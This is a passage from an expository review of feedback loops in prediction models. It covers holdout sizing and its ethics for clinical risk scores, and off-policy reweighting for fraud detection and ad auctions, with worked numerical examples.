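Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also claim that, in general, no method without a holdout can perform as well as one with a holdout. Their theorem covers any method whose average squared error stays above zero as N grows. It follows almost directly from this condition that the method's cost grows in proportion to N. It is harder to determine whether every method without a holdout meets the condition.

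They argue that it does when analysts have only people's features, scores and outcomes. Such records show g, the risk with the score in use, and many values of f are compatible with the same g. Knowing the old f does not help much either, since the hospital is updating because f has changed in some unknown way.

The argument is weaker when the hospital records its interventions. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that medical decisions are too nuanced for anyone to tell how far a score influenced them, and the family history example supports them. But they concede that other methods may have fewer drawbacks than a holdout where analysts can observe more or make simplifying assumptions. For instance, if a computer makes the decisions with known probabilities, analysts can reweight the records, as a later section explains. A hospital could also fix in advance what doctors must do at each score,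 which would make the score's effect easier to model. But this would take the decision away from the doctor and, in the United Kingdom, bring the score under the rules for medical devices.

The claim also concerns very large populations. A method with a small lasting error b loses about k₂ · b per person. If b is small enough, this is less than a hospital of ordinary size would lose by withholding scores. A holdout also has lasting error if staff remember the score, unless the hospital counts their new habits as part of usual care.

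Sometimes a hospital needs neither a holdout nor an alternative to one. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* argues that the need for a holdout depends on drift and on how strongly the score affects outcomes. If the population hardly changes, the hospital can keep the old score, and if doctors mostly ignore the score, ordinary retraining does little harm.

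### Using the records of everyone else

Training only on a random holdout leaves out most of the records. Simply adding them back would bring back the bias, as Muralidharan and colleagues explain for large recommendation systems. If 1% of the data come from random decisions and a model trains on everything, the other 99% dominate and bias its estimates. Giving the random 1% more weight reduces the bias only by making less use of the rest, and training on the 1% alone leaves too little data. They had more success estimating the effect of an action from the random data and using predictions from the ordinary data to make that estimate more precise.

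Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, apply a similar idea to testing models. They use a randomized trial, in which one group receives an intervention and a control group does not, to estimate how well a model predicts the outcome without the intervention. They measure this with the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the event than to one who does not. Using the control group alone gives an unbiased estimate, but a noisy one if the trial is small.

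Averaging the AUROCs of the two groups can favour the wrong model. Suppose one model gives high scores to the people the intervention helps most. The intervention prevents their events, so in the treated group their high scores look like false alarms. Another model that gives these people lower scores avoids this penalty. Chen and colleagues prove that the average ranks the worse model higher when this advantage is larger than that model's apparent lead.

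Their solution, nuisance parameter weighting, lets each treated person count partly as an event and partly as a non-event, in the proportions expected without the intervention. They calculate these weights in two ways and average the resulting AUROCs. For 100 treated patients with a 50% risk untreated and 10% treated, the calculation looks like this:

- Using estimated risk only, each patient counts as 0.5 of an event and 0.5 of a non-event, whatever happened to her. The total is 50 events.
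- Using observed outcomes and the estimated effect of treatment, which is 40 points, each of the 90 patients who stayed well counts as 0.4 of an event and 0.6 of a non-event. Each of the 10 who had the event counts as 1.4 events and −0.4 of a non-event. The total is 36 + 14 = 50 events.

Both calculations give 50, the number of events that would have occurred without treatment. The final figure is an average of the AUROCs from the control group and the reweighted treated group, weighted by the probability of assignment to each group. It is unbiased if the risk and effect estimates are unbiased.

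Chen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, drawing 200 people at a time and comparing 65 models. With accurate estimates of risk and effect, the method had a lower average error than the control group alone or the simple average. With poor estimates, it still beat the control group for most models, but it beat the simple average only for models with a true AUROC of about 0.7 or more. The estimates were the true values plus random noise, so they lacked the systematic error that a hospital's estimates could have.

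The next test used laboratory results for 15,806 patients with urinary tract infections. The laboratory had tested each infection for resistance to several antibiotics, so Chen and colleagues could imitate a trial by randomly assigning each patient to one of two drugs and hiding the result for the other. The method ranked 31 models more accurately than the control group alone did for samples of up to 1,000 patients, while the simple average ranked them less accurately. The "effect" here is the difference in resistance to the two drugs, so the test checks the statistics without an intervention that changes what happens to a patient.

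The real trial took place at Michigan Medicine, a university hospital system. Staff already called patients after discharge to prevent readmissions, and the trial randomized which of 1,518 patients were assigned a call. Within 30 days, 152 of the 876 patients assigned to a call (17.4%) and 124 of the 642 others (19.3%) had an unplanned readmission. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer risk model from the software company Epic predicted readmission better than the LACE index it was using.

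To have an 80% chance of detecting Epic's modest advantage, an analyst using only the control group would need a trial of more than 1,000 patients, including 423 controls. The trial would need close to 500 patients with the simple average and 200 with nuisance parameter weighting. Chen and colleagues describe this as a fivefold gain in efficiency.

The gain may be smaller elsewhere. The difference between 17.4% and 19.3% could be due to chance, so the calls may have changed few outcomes, and the treated group needed little correction. In a sample of 200, each patient's risk would also have to be estimated from only about 85 controls, with perhaps 16 readmissions among them. Errors in those estimates could favour whichever model's predictions resemble them. A high rate of detection does not prove that a method is right, because a method biased towards Epic would also detect an advantage easily.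 Chen and colleagues advise users to check the quality of their estimates first.

The Michigan trial withheld a telephone call rather than a score, but the same mathematics applies if the intervention is showing doctors the score. Patients whose doctors saw the score could then help a hospital judge how well a new model predicts risk under usual care. But 42% of the Michigan patients were controls, and a hospital would probably withhold scores from a much smaller share. With a 3% holdout, the formula puts 97% of the weight on the reweighted patients, and the hospital has to estimate both their risk under usual care and the effect of the score by comparing them with the small held-out group.

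## How large a holdout should be and who bears its cost

If a hospital withholds scores from too few patients, its next score will be inaccurate for everyone. If it withholds them from too many, it deprives patients of a useful score for a gain in accuracy that hardly matters. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues look for the holdout size with the lowest total cost, which is

L(n) = k₁ · n + k₂(n) · (N − n).

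N is the number of people who arrive between one update and the next, and n is the number held out. Each held-out person costs k₁ on average. Each person with a score costs k₂(n), which depends on n because the score comes from a model trained on n held-out people. The cost can be whatever the hospital wants to minimise, such as the number of events, or the money it spends on events and treatment together. (In the previous section, k₁ and k₂ measured losses compared with a perfect score. Here k₁ and k₂(n) are the whole cost per person.)

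The formula covers two periods. Patients held out at the end of the first bear the cost k₁ · n, but the score trained on their records is used for people who arrive in the second. A woman held out during her pregnancy benefits from the new score only if she becomes pregnant again.

### When there is a single best size

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that L(n) has a single minimum under four conditions:

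- k₁ stays the same however many people the hospital holds out.
- k₂(n) falls as n grows, because more data make a better score.
- Each additional person lowers k₂(n) by less than the one before.
- A score trained on very few people is worse than no score, and a score trained on enough people is better.

The proof looks at the slope of L:

L′(n) = k₁ − k₂(n) + k₂′(n) · (N − n).

With nobody held out, the slope is negative, because k₂(0) is larger than k₁ and k₂′ is negative. With everyone held out, the last term vanishes and the slope is positive. The slope rises steadily in between, so it passes through zero exactly once. At that point

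k₁ − k₂(n) = −k₂′(n) · (N − n).

The left side is what one more held-out person loses by going without a score. The right side is the total that everyone with a score gains from her data. Below this size, the gain from adding someone to the holdout is larger than her loss, and above it the loss is larger.

The fourth condition fails if doctors already have a rough score, perhaps based on expert opinion, that is better than none. It might then be best to hold nobody out, unless the data from a holdout would improve the rough score enough to justify collecting them.

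### A worked example

To test their methods, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use an invented case with N = 100,000, k₁ = 0.4 and

k₂(n) = 10,000 · n^(−1.2) + 0.2.

The 0.2 is the cost per person that would remain even with unlimited training data. The costs at several holdout sizes are as follows.

| Held out | Cost of held-out group | Cost of scored group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 53,590 | 55,590 |
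| 8,238 | 3,300 | 36,700 | 40,000 |
| 13,650 | 5,460 | 26,690 | 32,150 |
| 27,300 | 10,920 | 17,990 | 28,910 |
| 54,600 | 21,840 | 10,020 | 31,860 |
| Everyone | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 |

The total is lowest when about 27,300 people are held out. Holding out half or twice as many raises it by a tenth, and any size from 20,000 to 40,000 keeps it within about 3% of the minimum, so the hospital does not need to find the exact size. With 8,238 people held out, the score is exactly as good as no score.

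Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring toward a larger holdout, because total harm rises slowly when the holdout is larger than the best size and can rise steeply when it is smaller. The steep rise assumes that the hospital uses a score that is worse than none. If the hospital tested the score first and rejected it, the small holdout would do no more harm than having no score at all.

A holdout of 27% is a heavy burden, and it is that large in large part because the population is small. With ten million people and the same k₁ and k₂(n), the best holdout is about 225,000, or just over 2%. Where the square-root growth described in the previous section applies, quadrupling the population only doubles the holdout. Hospitals with similar patients could therefore hold out far fewer of them by training one score together.

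A better type of model can need a larger holdout. In another simulation, with 5,000 people and a non-linear true risk, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) led to lower costs than logistic regression at every holdout size. Its best holdout was also larger, because it was still improving with more data.

### The pre-eclampsia estimate

A hospital knows roughly how many patients to expect, and it can estimate k₁ from records of people without scores. Estimating k₂(n) is harder because the hospital has to predict the results of scores that nobody has used. It could give some patients scores deliberately trained on less data and count the events, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider this expensive and ethically doubtful. They prefer to measure how a score's error shrinks with more training data, then convert error into cost using a few direct estimates or expert opinion.

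They apply this approach to the ASPRE score in a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year, or 400,000 over five years. They assume doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women who seem most at risk. Without the score, doctors choose these women using existing guidelines, which identify about 20% of those who would develop pre-eclampsia. The original ASPRE data were not available, so they estimate the learning curve from synthetic data.

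In the final version, published in 2025, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimate that the best holdout is 12,684 women (90% interval 10,811 to 14,556), assuming that k₂(n) follows a power law, as in the worked example. A second algorithm, which allows the curve to take other shapes, gives 13,313. Their 2023 preprint gave 10,271 with the power law, and its interval, 8,103 to 12,438, does not contain the later power-law estimate. The choice between these sizes hardly matters, because the predicted totals range only from 8,164 to 8,177 cases over five years.

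The inputs have larger problems. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues define α as the reduction in risk from aspirin, 0.37, but their formula multiplies the untreated risk by α, as if aspirin left only 37% of that risk instead of about 63%. Both versions therefore make aspirin look much more effective than it is.

The figures for k₁ and k₂(n) also come from studies with different rates of pre-eclampsia, 2.7% and 2.5%. The published risks are 2.354% for a held-out woman and 2.034% for a woman with a score, a gap of 0.32 percentage points. Scaling the first study to the second study's rate lowers the held-out risk to about 2.15% and the gap to 0.12 points. Also correcting the effect of aspirin reduces the gap to about 0.07 points.

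| Over five years, with 12,684 women held out | As published | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Additional cases in the holdout | 41 | 9 |
| Cases the score prevents among other women | 1,240 | 260 |

If both risks refer to the same population, the effect of aspirin does not change the best size. A weaker drug makes the score less useful to each woman, but it also makes accuracy less valuable, and the two changes cancel. Using one base rate does change the best size, because it narrows the gap and each woman then loses less by being held out. The corrected optimum would be larger than 12,684, with less harm to each woman. The corrected figures still depend on synthetic data and a simplified prescribing rule, so they illustrate the method and should not guide a hospital's policy.

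### One patient's loss and everyone else's gain

At the minimum in the worked example, holding out one more person makes that person lose 0.152, while about 72,700 people gain 0.000002 each. The two totals are equal, so the exchange is fair as measured by L(n), but a doctor who has to withhold the score from that one person may disagree.

Her objection is strong. Doctors owe each patient the best care they can give, and *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* accepts that this duty of beneficence includes considering an accurate score when one is available. The hospital uses the score because it believes the score helps, yet it withholds the score from a patient who will gain nothing in return, usually without telling her. If she knew the score existed, she would reasonably expect to receive it.

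The hospital can keep an ageing score, retrain it on records that the score has distorted, or hold people out. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* argues that each choice violates some ethical principle, so a violation is not enough to rule out any of them. Retraining on the distorted records, known as naive updating, exposes every later patient to errors, and the largest errors affect high-risk patients whom treatment would have helped most. Those patients did not agree to the risk either. Held-out patients at least keep access to every treatment.

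A woman in the pre-eclampsia example also has reason to accept the lottery before she knows its result. Under a lasting policy of holdouts, she has about a 3% chance of going without a score and a 97% chance of receiving one that earlier women's records have kept accurate. On the published figures, her average risk is 2.04%, compared with 2.35% if nobody had a score.

This argument is persuasive when the person made worse off loses little, but much weaker when she may die. The cost formula does not distinguish the two cases, because multiplying every cost in L(n) by ten leaves the minimum at the same n. With learning curves of the same shape, the best holdout for a score that predicts tooth decay is as large as for one that predicts fatal infections. A hospital therefore has to decide separately how much harm it may impose on one person. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues allow for a strict limit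 by treating k₁ as infinite where nobody may go without a score, in which case the hospital must use a less accurate score.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* contrasts two real models. SPARRA predicts emergency hospital admission within a year for patients in Scotland. Its scores are only a small part of what general practitioners consider, and any harm from withholding one is likely to be small and delayed, so a holdout without individual consent could be defensible. The Epic Sepsis Model recalculates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes for patients already in hospital. Withholding its alerts could lead staff to miss a case that needs immediate treatment, and the patients may be too ill to give valid consent. The paper rejects a holdout for this model, with or without consent.

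The contrast assumes that both models help. If a hospital has never shown that its score improves outcomes, it does not know whether held-out patients lose anything, and it has good reason to find out. Even a score that once helped may have become misleading as the population changed. Holding people out just before an update keeps the data recent and also means that patients go without the old score when it is least accurate.

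### Consent and fairness

Asking for volunteers respects patients' autonomy better than a secret lottery, because volunteers know what they are giving up and the hospital can let them withdraw and see their scores at any time. But volunteers may be unrepresentative, and withdrawals can add to the bias. Worried patients may be at higher risk than their records suggest. If they are, and they leave the holdout to see their scores, the new score will be too low for patients like them.

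In the United Kingdom, a hospital does not need consent to use a model in patients' care, and does not necessarily need it to train a model on their records, although patients can opt out of having their data used for research. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* argues that withholding a score is different because it may deny the patient a benefit, so consent may be ethically necessary even where the law does not require it for using the data. The paper also warns that holdouts without consent could damage trust in the health system. A hospital could announce publicly that it withholds scores at random and let patients opt out, which would bias the data only slightly if few did.

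Random selection also spreads the burden fairly, since no group is more likely than another to go without scores. Selecting whole clinics gives every patient at a clinic the same standard of care, so no doctor has to treat two patients differently. However, it makes care depend on where people live, and a few clinics may not represent the country. Relying on volunteers can also be unfair, because staff may pressure patients, or members of a small group may feel obliged to volunteer so that the score works for people like them.

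Choosing the holdout by fair lottery can still produce a score that is less accurate for small groups. If a group makes up 2% of pregnancies, a random holdout of 12,684 contains about 254 of its members, of whom perhaps six will develop pre-eclampsia. Six cases are too few to show whether the group's risk factors differ from everyone else's. To make the score more accurate for this group, the hospital could hold out a larger share of its members, but they would then bear more of the burden than other patients.

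### How a holdout differs from a clinical trial

Randomized trials are usually justified by equipoise, which means that the medical community does not know which treatment is better. A holdout resembles a trial's control group, but this justification does not apply once a hospital has established that its score helps. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* instead justifies the holdout by its purpose, which is to restore a standard of care that is getting worse as the score ages, rather than to improve on a stable one as a trial does.

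A holdout also differs from a trial in size and duration. Researchers usually make a trial large enough to detect a difference between two groups, and they stop when they have an answer. A hospital sizes a holdout to minimise the combined cost to the people held out and the people scored, and it must hold out new people at every update for as long as it uses the score.

Equipoise does apply when a score is new. Researchers in Wales used a stepped-wedge trial, in which sites start using an intervention at different, randomly chosen times, to study a model that predicts emergency admissions. Sites still waiting for the score can supply records of care without it, and nobody loses a tool they already had. This works only during the first rollout, and analysts must separate the score's effect from other changes over time, because more sites use it in the later months.

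### Reducing the harm

The most obvious protection is to exempt the patients at highest risk from the holdout. Suppose 10,000 of a hospital's 100,000 patients are at high risk, and 20% of them have the event under usual care but only 15% do when doctors see the score. The hospital can hold out 5% of these patients, the same share as for everyone else, or only 1%, or none.

| High-risk patients held out | Additional events | 95% margin of error for their risk under usual care |
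|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | ±3.5 points |
| 100 | 5 | ±7.8 points |
| None | 0 | No estimate |

If high-risk patients are completely exempt from the holdout, the new model's estimates of their risk have to be extrapolated from the records of people at lower risk. Any change in their risk since the last update will not show up in the data. Holding out 1% of them prevents most of the harm and still allows a rough estimate of their risk. Analysts must then give each held-out high-risk patient five times the weight of the other held-out patients, or high-risk cases will be underrepresented in the training data.

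The exemption also has to follow a fixed rule based on recorded features, such as a cut-off on the old score. A computer can apply the rule before the lottery without showing the score to staff. The held-out patients are then still a random sample of the patients below the cut-off, which they would not be if doctors chose whom to exempt.

Shortening the holdout protects patients only if it also reduces the number held out. At 80,000 pregnancies a year, the hospital could reach a holdout of 12,684 women by holding out every woman for about two months, or 16% of women for a year. Holding out everyone for two months gives more recent data, but it may miss seasonal differences, and doctors who used the score the week before will still remember what they learned from it. If the hospital instead holds out 16% of women for two months, it has only about 2,100 women to learn from, which may be too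 few for a good score.

A short holdout does not work for some predictions, such as QRISK3's ten-year risk scores. If doctors see a held-out patient's score after one year and prescribe statins, the remaining nine years no longer show what would have happened without the score. The hospital would have to withhold the score for ten years or train only on early events.

In trials, a committee often follows the results and stops early if one group is doing much worse. The same rule would protect held-out patients, but it would also distort the data. Suppose the true risk under usual care is 10%, and the hospital plans to hold out 1,000 people but will stop after 500 if at least 60 have had the event. About one holdout in twelve will stop early by chance alone, with an average event rate of about 12.5%. A score trained on these stopped holdouts would overstate risk and rest on half the intended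 data. If the score is very effective, a rule that compares held-out patients with scored ones may stop nearly every holdout, since the hospital expected the held-out patients to do worse. The hospital therefore needs to decide in advance how much harm it will accept, and to treat the records from a stopped holdout with caution.

Analysts can also reduce n by getting more information from each record. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest combining data from successive holdouts, or using the scored patients to estimate part of the score's effect, but they have not worked out either method.

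Where no holdout is acceptable, a hospital can still try not to underestimate anyone's risk. Some of the same researchers updated SPARRA without a holdout by refitting the model to the affected records and giving each patient the higher of the old and refitted scores. The patient with a 50% untreated risk in the earlier example would get a refitted score of 30%, so she would keep her 50%. But she would also keep it if her untreated risk had fallen to 20%, and repeating the procedure could never lower her score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider the method satisfactory for a single update but not for regular use, because exaggerated scores lead to overtreatment and take attention away from patients in greater need.

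### Legal duties on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that keep learning once in use. Developers must remove the risk that biased outputs will affect the system's later inputs, or limit it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), reports that an amending law has postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

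The article does not require a holdout or any other particular method. It also may not cover a score that analysts refit every five years, since each new version could count as a separate system rather than one that keeps learning. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe European practice as treating versions separately, with a new approval for every update. Regulators could use these approvals to ask whether the old score influenced the new training data. In the United States, a 2019 proposal for medical software would let developers make updates without requesting approval each time, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that bias from naive updating could then go unnoticed. They also found no mention of the problem in TRIPOD, the standard guideline for reporting prediction models.

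## Reweighting logged decisions whose probabilities are known

In online payment fraud detection, a computer scores each charge and decides whether to block it, without human review. The payment company can therefore randomize the decision by letting through a few of the charges its model would block, and record the exact probability that each charge had of getting through. From those records it can estimate how much fraud would have occurred without any blocking, or under a rule it has never used.

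Blocking produces selective labels, because nobody finds out whether a blocked charge was fraudulent. Manapat's 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, explains how the payment company Stripe dealt with this. In his illustration, engineers train a fraud model on nine months of payments and use it to block every charge that scores above 50. A year later they retrain it with the same features on newer payments, and it does much worse in validation. Manapat attributes most of the decline to the blocking, which removed the clearest cases of fraud from the new data, though fraudsters may also have changed their habits. A Stripe speaker at the PyData conference said that models trained this way would "forget" how to detect fraud.

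### From one rule's decisions to another's results

Off-policy estimation uses decisions made by one rule, the logging policy, to estimate what another rule, the target policy, would have produced. Let q(a | x) be the propensity of decision a under the logging policy, for a case with features x, and let π(a | x) be its probability under the target policy. The average outcome under the target policy is

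V = E[ Σₐ π(a | x) · E(Y | x, a) ] = E[ Σₐ q(a | x) · (π(a | x) / q(a | x)) · E(Y | x, a) ].

The second expression only multiplies and divides by q. But it is an average over the decisions that the logging policy actually made, with each outcome multiplied by π/q, so an analyst can estimate it from n logged decisions:

V̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢ · Yᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / q(aᵢ | xᵢ).

If the target policy always makes the same decision, such as releasing every charge, the weight is 1/q for cases that received that decision and zero for the rest, which is inverse-propensity weighting.

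Reweighting requires exchangeability, which means that among cases with the same recorded features, the decision was unrelated to the counterfactual outcomes. This condition can fail when doctors base decisions on a patient's unrecorded family history, a problem that randomizing the decisions prevents. Reweighting also requires positivity, which means that the logging policy had some chance of making every decision that the target policy might make.

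### Ten thousand blocked charges

Suppose a model would block 10,000 charges, and the company releases each with a probability of 5%. About 500 get through, and 300 of these turn out to be fraudulent. Each released charge has a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, so the company estimates that 6,000 of the 10,000 charges are fraudulent and 4,000 are legitimate. The company could not have learned from its ordinary records that the model is wrong about two in five of the charges it would block.

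The same log can show what would happen if the company raised its threshold from 50 to 70.

| Score | Released | Fraudulent among them | Estimated fraudulent charges | Estimated legitimate charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70 | 200 | 60 | 1,200 | 2,800 |
| Above 70 | 300 | 240 | 4,800 | 1,200 |

Blocking only charges above 70 would let through 2,800 more legitimate charges and 1,200 more fraudulent ones than blocking those above 50. Manapat stresses that a company can compare any number of models and thresholds this way, whereas an ordinary experiment tests only the versions the company deploys.

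The estimate assumes that nobody changes their behaviour in response to the new rule. If the company announced that it would stop blocking, criminals would probably send it more stolen cards, and the 6,000 would be far too low.

For each charge, Stripe's system logs the score, the release probability, what the model alone would have done and what the system did. It has to save the probability at the time of the decision, since the model that produced it may soon be unavailable. *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulated benchmark for debt collection, also flags the decisions made at random, which matters because hidden factors can influence the incumbent rule's other decisions.

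Errors in the logged probabilities cause errors in the estimate. If a software fault releases only 4% of the charges while the log shows 5%, about 400 get through and the fraud estimate falls from 6,000 to 4,800. In experiments on public datasets, *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) likewise found that noise in the logged probabilities markedly increased the bias of inverse-propensity weighting. Averaging the weights, with zero for each blocked charge, reveals the software fault. The average should be about 1, but here it is 400 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.8.

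Manapat warns that cardholders can take weeks or months to dispute a charge, so the most recent payments are not yet usable. He also warns that someone with a stolen card may try it ten times in a row, and those ten charges may contain little more information than one. He recommends drawing one random number for each payment session and using it to release or block every charge in that session.

### The error in the estimate

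Each fraudulent charge adds 20 to the estimate with probability 0.05 and otherwise adds nothing. The variance of that contribution is (1 − 0.05)/0.05 = 19. With 6,000 fraudulent charges the total variance is 114,000, so the standard error is about 340.

Much of this error comes from the number of charges released, which varies by about 22 either side of 500. If 520 get through and 60% are fraudulent as before, the plain estimate is 312 × 20 = 6,240. The weights then add up to 10,400 charges, although the company knows that there were 10,000. The self-normalized estimator corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n:

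V̂ₛₙ = Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

With 520 releases it gives 312/520 = 60%, or 6,000 charges. The remaining error comes only from which charges happened to get through, and the standard error is

√(19 × (6,000 × 0.4² + 4,000 × 0.6²)) ≈ 215.

The self-normalized estimator is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the log grows. In tests on synthetic data, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) found that the estimator reduced the error in some settings with very large weights, made little difference in others and was slightly worse in a few. The estimator can also hide a gap in the log. If the company never releases charges that score above 90, dividing by the sum of the weights amounts to assuming that those charges have the same fraud rate as the rest.

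Releasing fewer charges lets through less fraud but makes both estimates less precise.

| Share released | Weight | Fraudulent charges let through | Standard error, plain | Standard error, self-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1,200 | 155 | 98 |
| 5% | 20 | 300 | 338 | 214 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 771 | 487 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6 | 2,448 | 1,548 |

Manapat compares the fraud that Stripe lets through to a monthly budget that a risk team gives the engineers. Stripe spends most of it near the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, and releases fewer charges as the score rises. A short calculation partly supports this policy. It assumes that every fraudulent charge costs the same and that analysts apply the self-normalized estimator separately at each score. For a given budget, they can then estimate total fraud most precisely if the release probability is proportional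 to √(1 − f), where f is the fraud rate at that score. Stripe should therefore release charges with a 99% fraud rate about one-seventh as often as charges with a 50% rate.

Manapat mentions releasing perhaps one in 10,000 of the charges with the highest score, which gives each released charge a much larger weight of 10,000. When Stripe first tracked its model's accuracy over a rolling 90-day window, the figures fluctuated because a single charge with that weight could enter or leave the window. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², falls when a few large weights dominate an estimate. The 500 released charges with a weight of 20 have an effective sample size of 500, but adding one charge with a weight of 10,000 reduces it to 4. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends rejecting any estimate whose effective sample size is below 1% of the actual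 one. This estimate, at about 0.8%, would just fail that test.

How a company randomizes its choices can matter more than how much data it collects. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) prove in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that choosing every option equally often gives the smallest worst-case error when a company knows nothing about the outcomes or the policy it will want to evaluate. A company that knows more can do much better. The researchers simulated a recommendation service with 10,000 items and a target policy that shows only the ten best. When the logging policy chose among the ten items with the highest estimated appeal, 1,000 records gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records of uniformly random choices. This requires good estimates of appeal beforehand, because if the logging policy leaves out an item that the target policy would show, positivity fails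 and more data will not remove the bias.

### Clipping the largest weights

Suppose the company also blocks 100 charges with extreme scores, 95 of them fraudulent, and releases each with a probability of one in 1,000. Nine times out of ten, none gets through, and the estimate includes none of the 95 frauds. Each fraudulent charge that gets through adds 1,000 to the estimate. These 100 charges raise the typical (root-mean-square) error of the plain estimate from 338 to 457.

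Clipping limits the effect of very large weights by capping every weight at a maximum M. With M = 100, a released extreme charge counts as 100 charges instead of 1,000. The estimate is then about 86 too low on average, but its typical error falls to 350. A cap that is too low can add a large bias. With M = 10, clipping would halve every weight in the main group, and the company would estimate about 3,000 fraudulent charges instead of 6,000.

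Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, set the largest weights to zero and then calculate how much bias this could introduce. If the company discards the 100 extreme charges, between 0 and 100 frauds are missing, so it can add that range to its estimate. The range reflects what the logging policy did not explore, and the company can narrow it only by changing how it randomizes. Bottou and colleagues separately report the ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the company collects more data of the same kind.

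The usual confidence intervals can be unreliable when a few weights are enormous, because the estimates then don't follow the bell curve those intervals assume, according to *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), which studied logged advertisements. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) shows how, in a system whose outcomes arrive late, noisy estimates, unreliable intervals and the choice of estimator can combine to reverse a decision about which policy to adopt.

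### The Bing experiments

Manapat says that a paper on advertising from Microsoft and Facebook inspired Stripe's approach. The description fits the work of Bottou and colleagues on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Search engines have the same problem as payment companies because users can click only on the ads they see. On Bing, an ad needed a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear above the search results instead of beside them. Bottou and colleagues wanted to know how higher or lower reserves would have changed Bing's clicks and revenue.

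For five weeks, Bing multiplied the reserves on each page in a test group by a random number. The numbers averaged 1, and 95% of them were between 0.52 and 1.74. The researchers then reweighted the 22 million resulting pages. To estimate the effect of lowering reserves by 18%, for instance, they would count a page with a multiplier of 0.8 as about 1.2 pages and a page with a multiplier of 1.5 as about 0.3.

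During the same weeks, Bing ran a second group of pages with reserves actually reduced by about 18%, and that group's revenue and numbers of advertisements and clicks closely matched the estimates. Compared with a third group without randomization, the randomized pages had slightly more advertisements above the results, but no statistically significant difference in clicks or revenue.

The estimates became much less certain for reserves outside the range that the random multipliers had covered. Bottou and colleagues extended this range without collecting more data. Users see the advertisements but not the reserves, and many different multipliers would have put the same advertisements on a page. The researchers therefore weighted each page by how likely its set of advertisements was under the new reserves relative to the old ones. These weights vary less than weights based on the probability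 of the exact multiplier. Bottou and colleagues also describe subtracting a prediction of the outcome before weighting, a form of the doubly robust estimator that a later section explains.

This is strong evidence that the method works under favourable conditions, with millions of pages, small random changes and results that arrive within seconds. It does not cover slower feedback, which Bottou and colleagues left out of these estimates. For example, advertisers might change their bids after a lasting change in the reserves, and users who saw too many irrelevant advertisements might learn to ignore them all.

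### Deterministic rules

If the company blocks every charge above 50, the release probability for those charges is zero and their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. The log would be the same whether the 10,000 blocked charges were all fraudulent or all legitimate, so no calculation on it can distinguish the two cases, even with ten years of such records.

Insurers face this problem when they investigate only the most suspicious claims, because they discover fraud only where they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that they can keep learning the wrong signs of fraud. The paper recommends choosing claims at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted chance of fraud. The most suspicious claims are still the most likely to be investigated, and the insurer can use the known selection probabilities for weighting. The benefit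 is hard to measure on real claims because that would require a set of claims investigated at random.

The randomness can also come from users instead of the system. A search engine may always rank its results in the same order, but users vary in how far down they look. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) therefore uses the probability that a user clicks on an item, estimated from the log, instead of the probability that the system showed it in a given position. This works only for items that users had some chance of seeing and clicking, so it doesn't work for blocked charges, which users have no chance to respond to.

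### Training on weighted records

To train a new fraud score, Stripe drops the blocked charges and weights the others. Engineers choose the model f that minimises

Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), Yᵢ) / qᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the charges that went through, ℓ measures the error of a prediction, and qᵢ is the charge's release probability. Charges that the old model would have allowed anyway have a weight of 1, and those released at random have a weight of 20. Letting the charge through is the baseline decision here, so the model learns E[Y0|X], the risk of fraud if the company does not intervene.

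The random releases matter more to this training than the weights do. Released charges have the same fraud rate as blocked charges with the same features, so a flexible model with enough data would learn the right rates even without weights. A simpler model cannot fit every kind of charge well. Without weights, it would mainly fit the ordinary charges, which vastly outnumber the released ones, and be less accurate on the suspicious charges that the score is supposed to sort.

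A company can also train a decision rule directly, without a score, by searching for the rule with the lowest estimated loss on the logged decisions. This is riskier than evaluating one rule chosen in advance, because a search through thousands of rules tends to find one that looks good by chance on a few heavily weighted records. Bottou and colleagues avoided this when they tuned Bing's auction on another 12 million pages. They gave no credit for results from settings that had rarely been tried at random, and so looked for the rule with the best guaranteed performance.

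Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, turn this caution into a general training method. They prove that, with high probability, the true loss of every rule under consideration is at most its clipped estimate plus a margin that grows with the variance of that estimate. Their method therefore chooses the rule h that minimises

R̂ᴹ(h) + λ · √(Var(h)/n),

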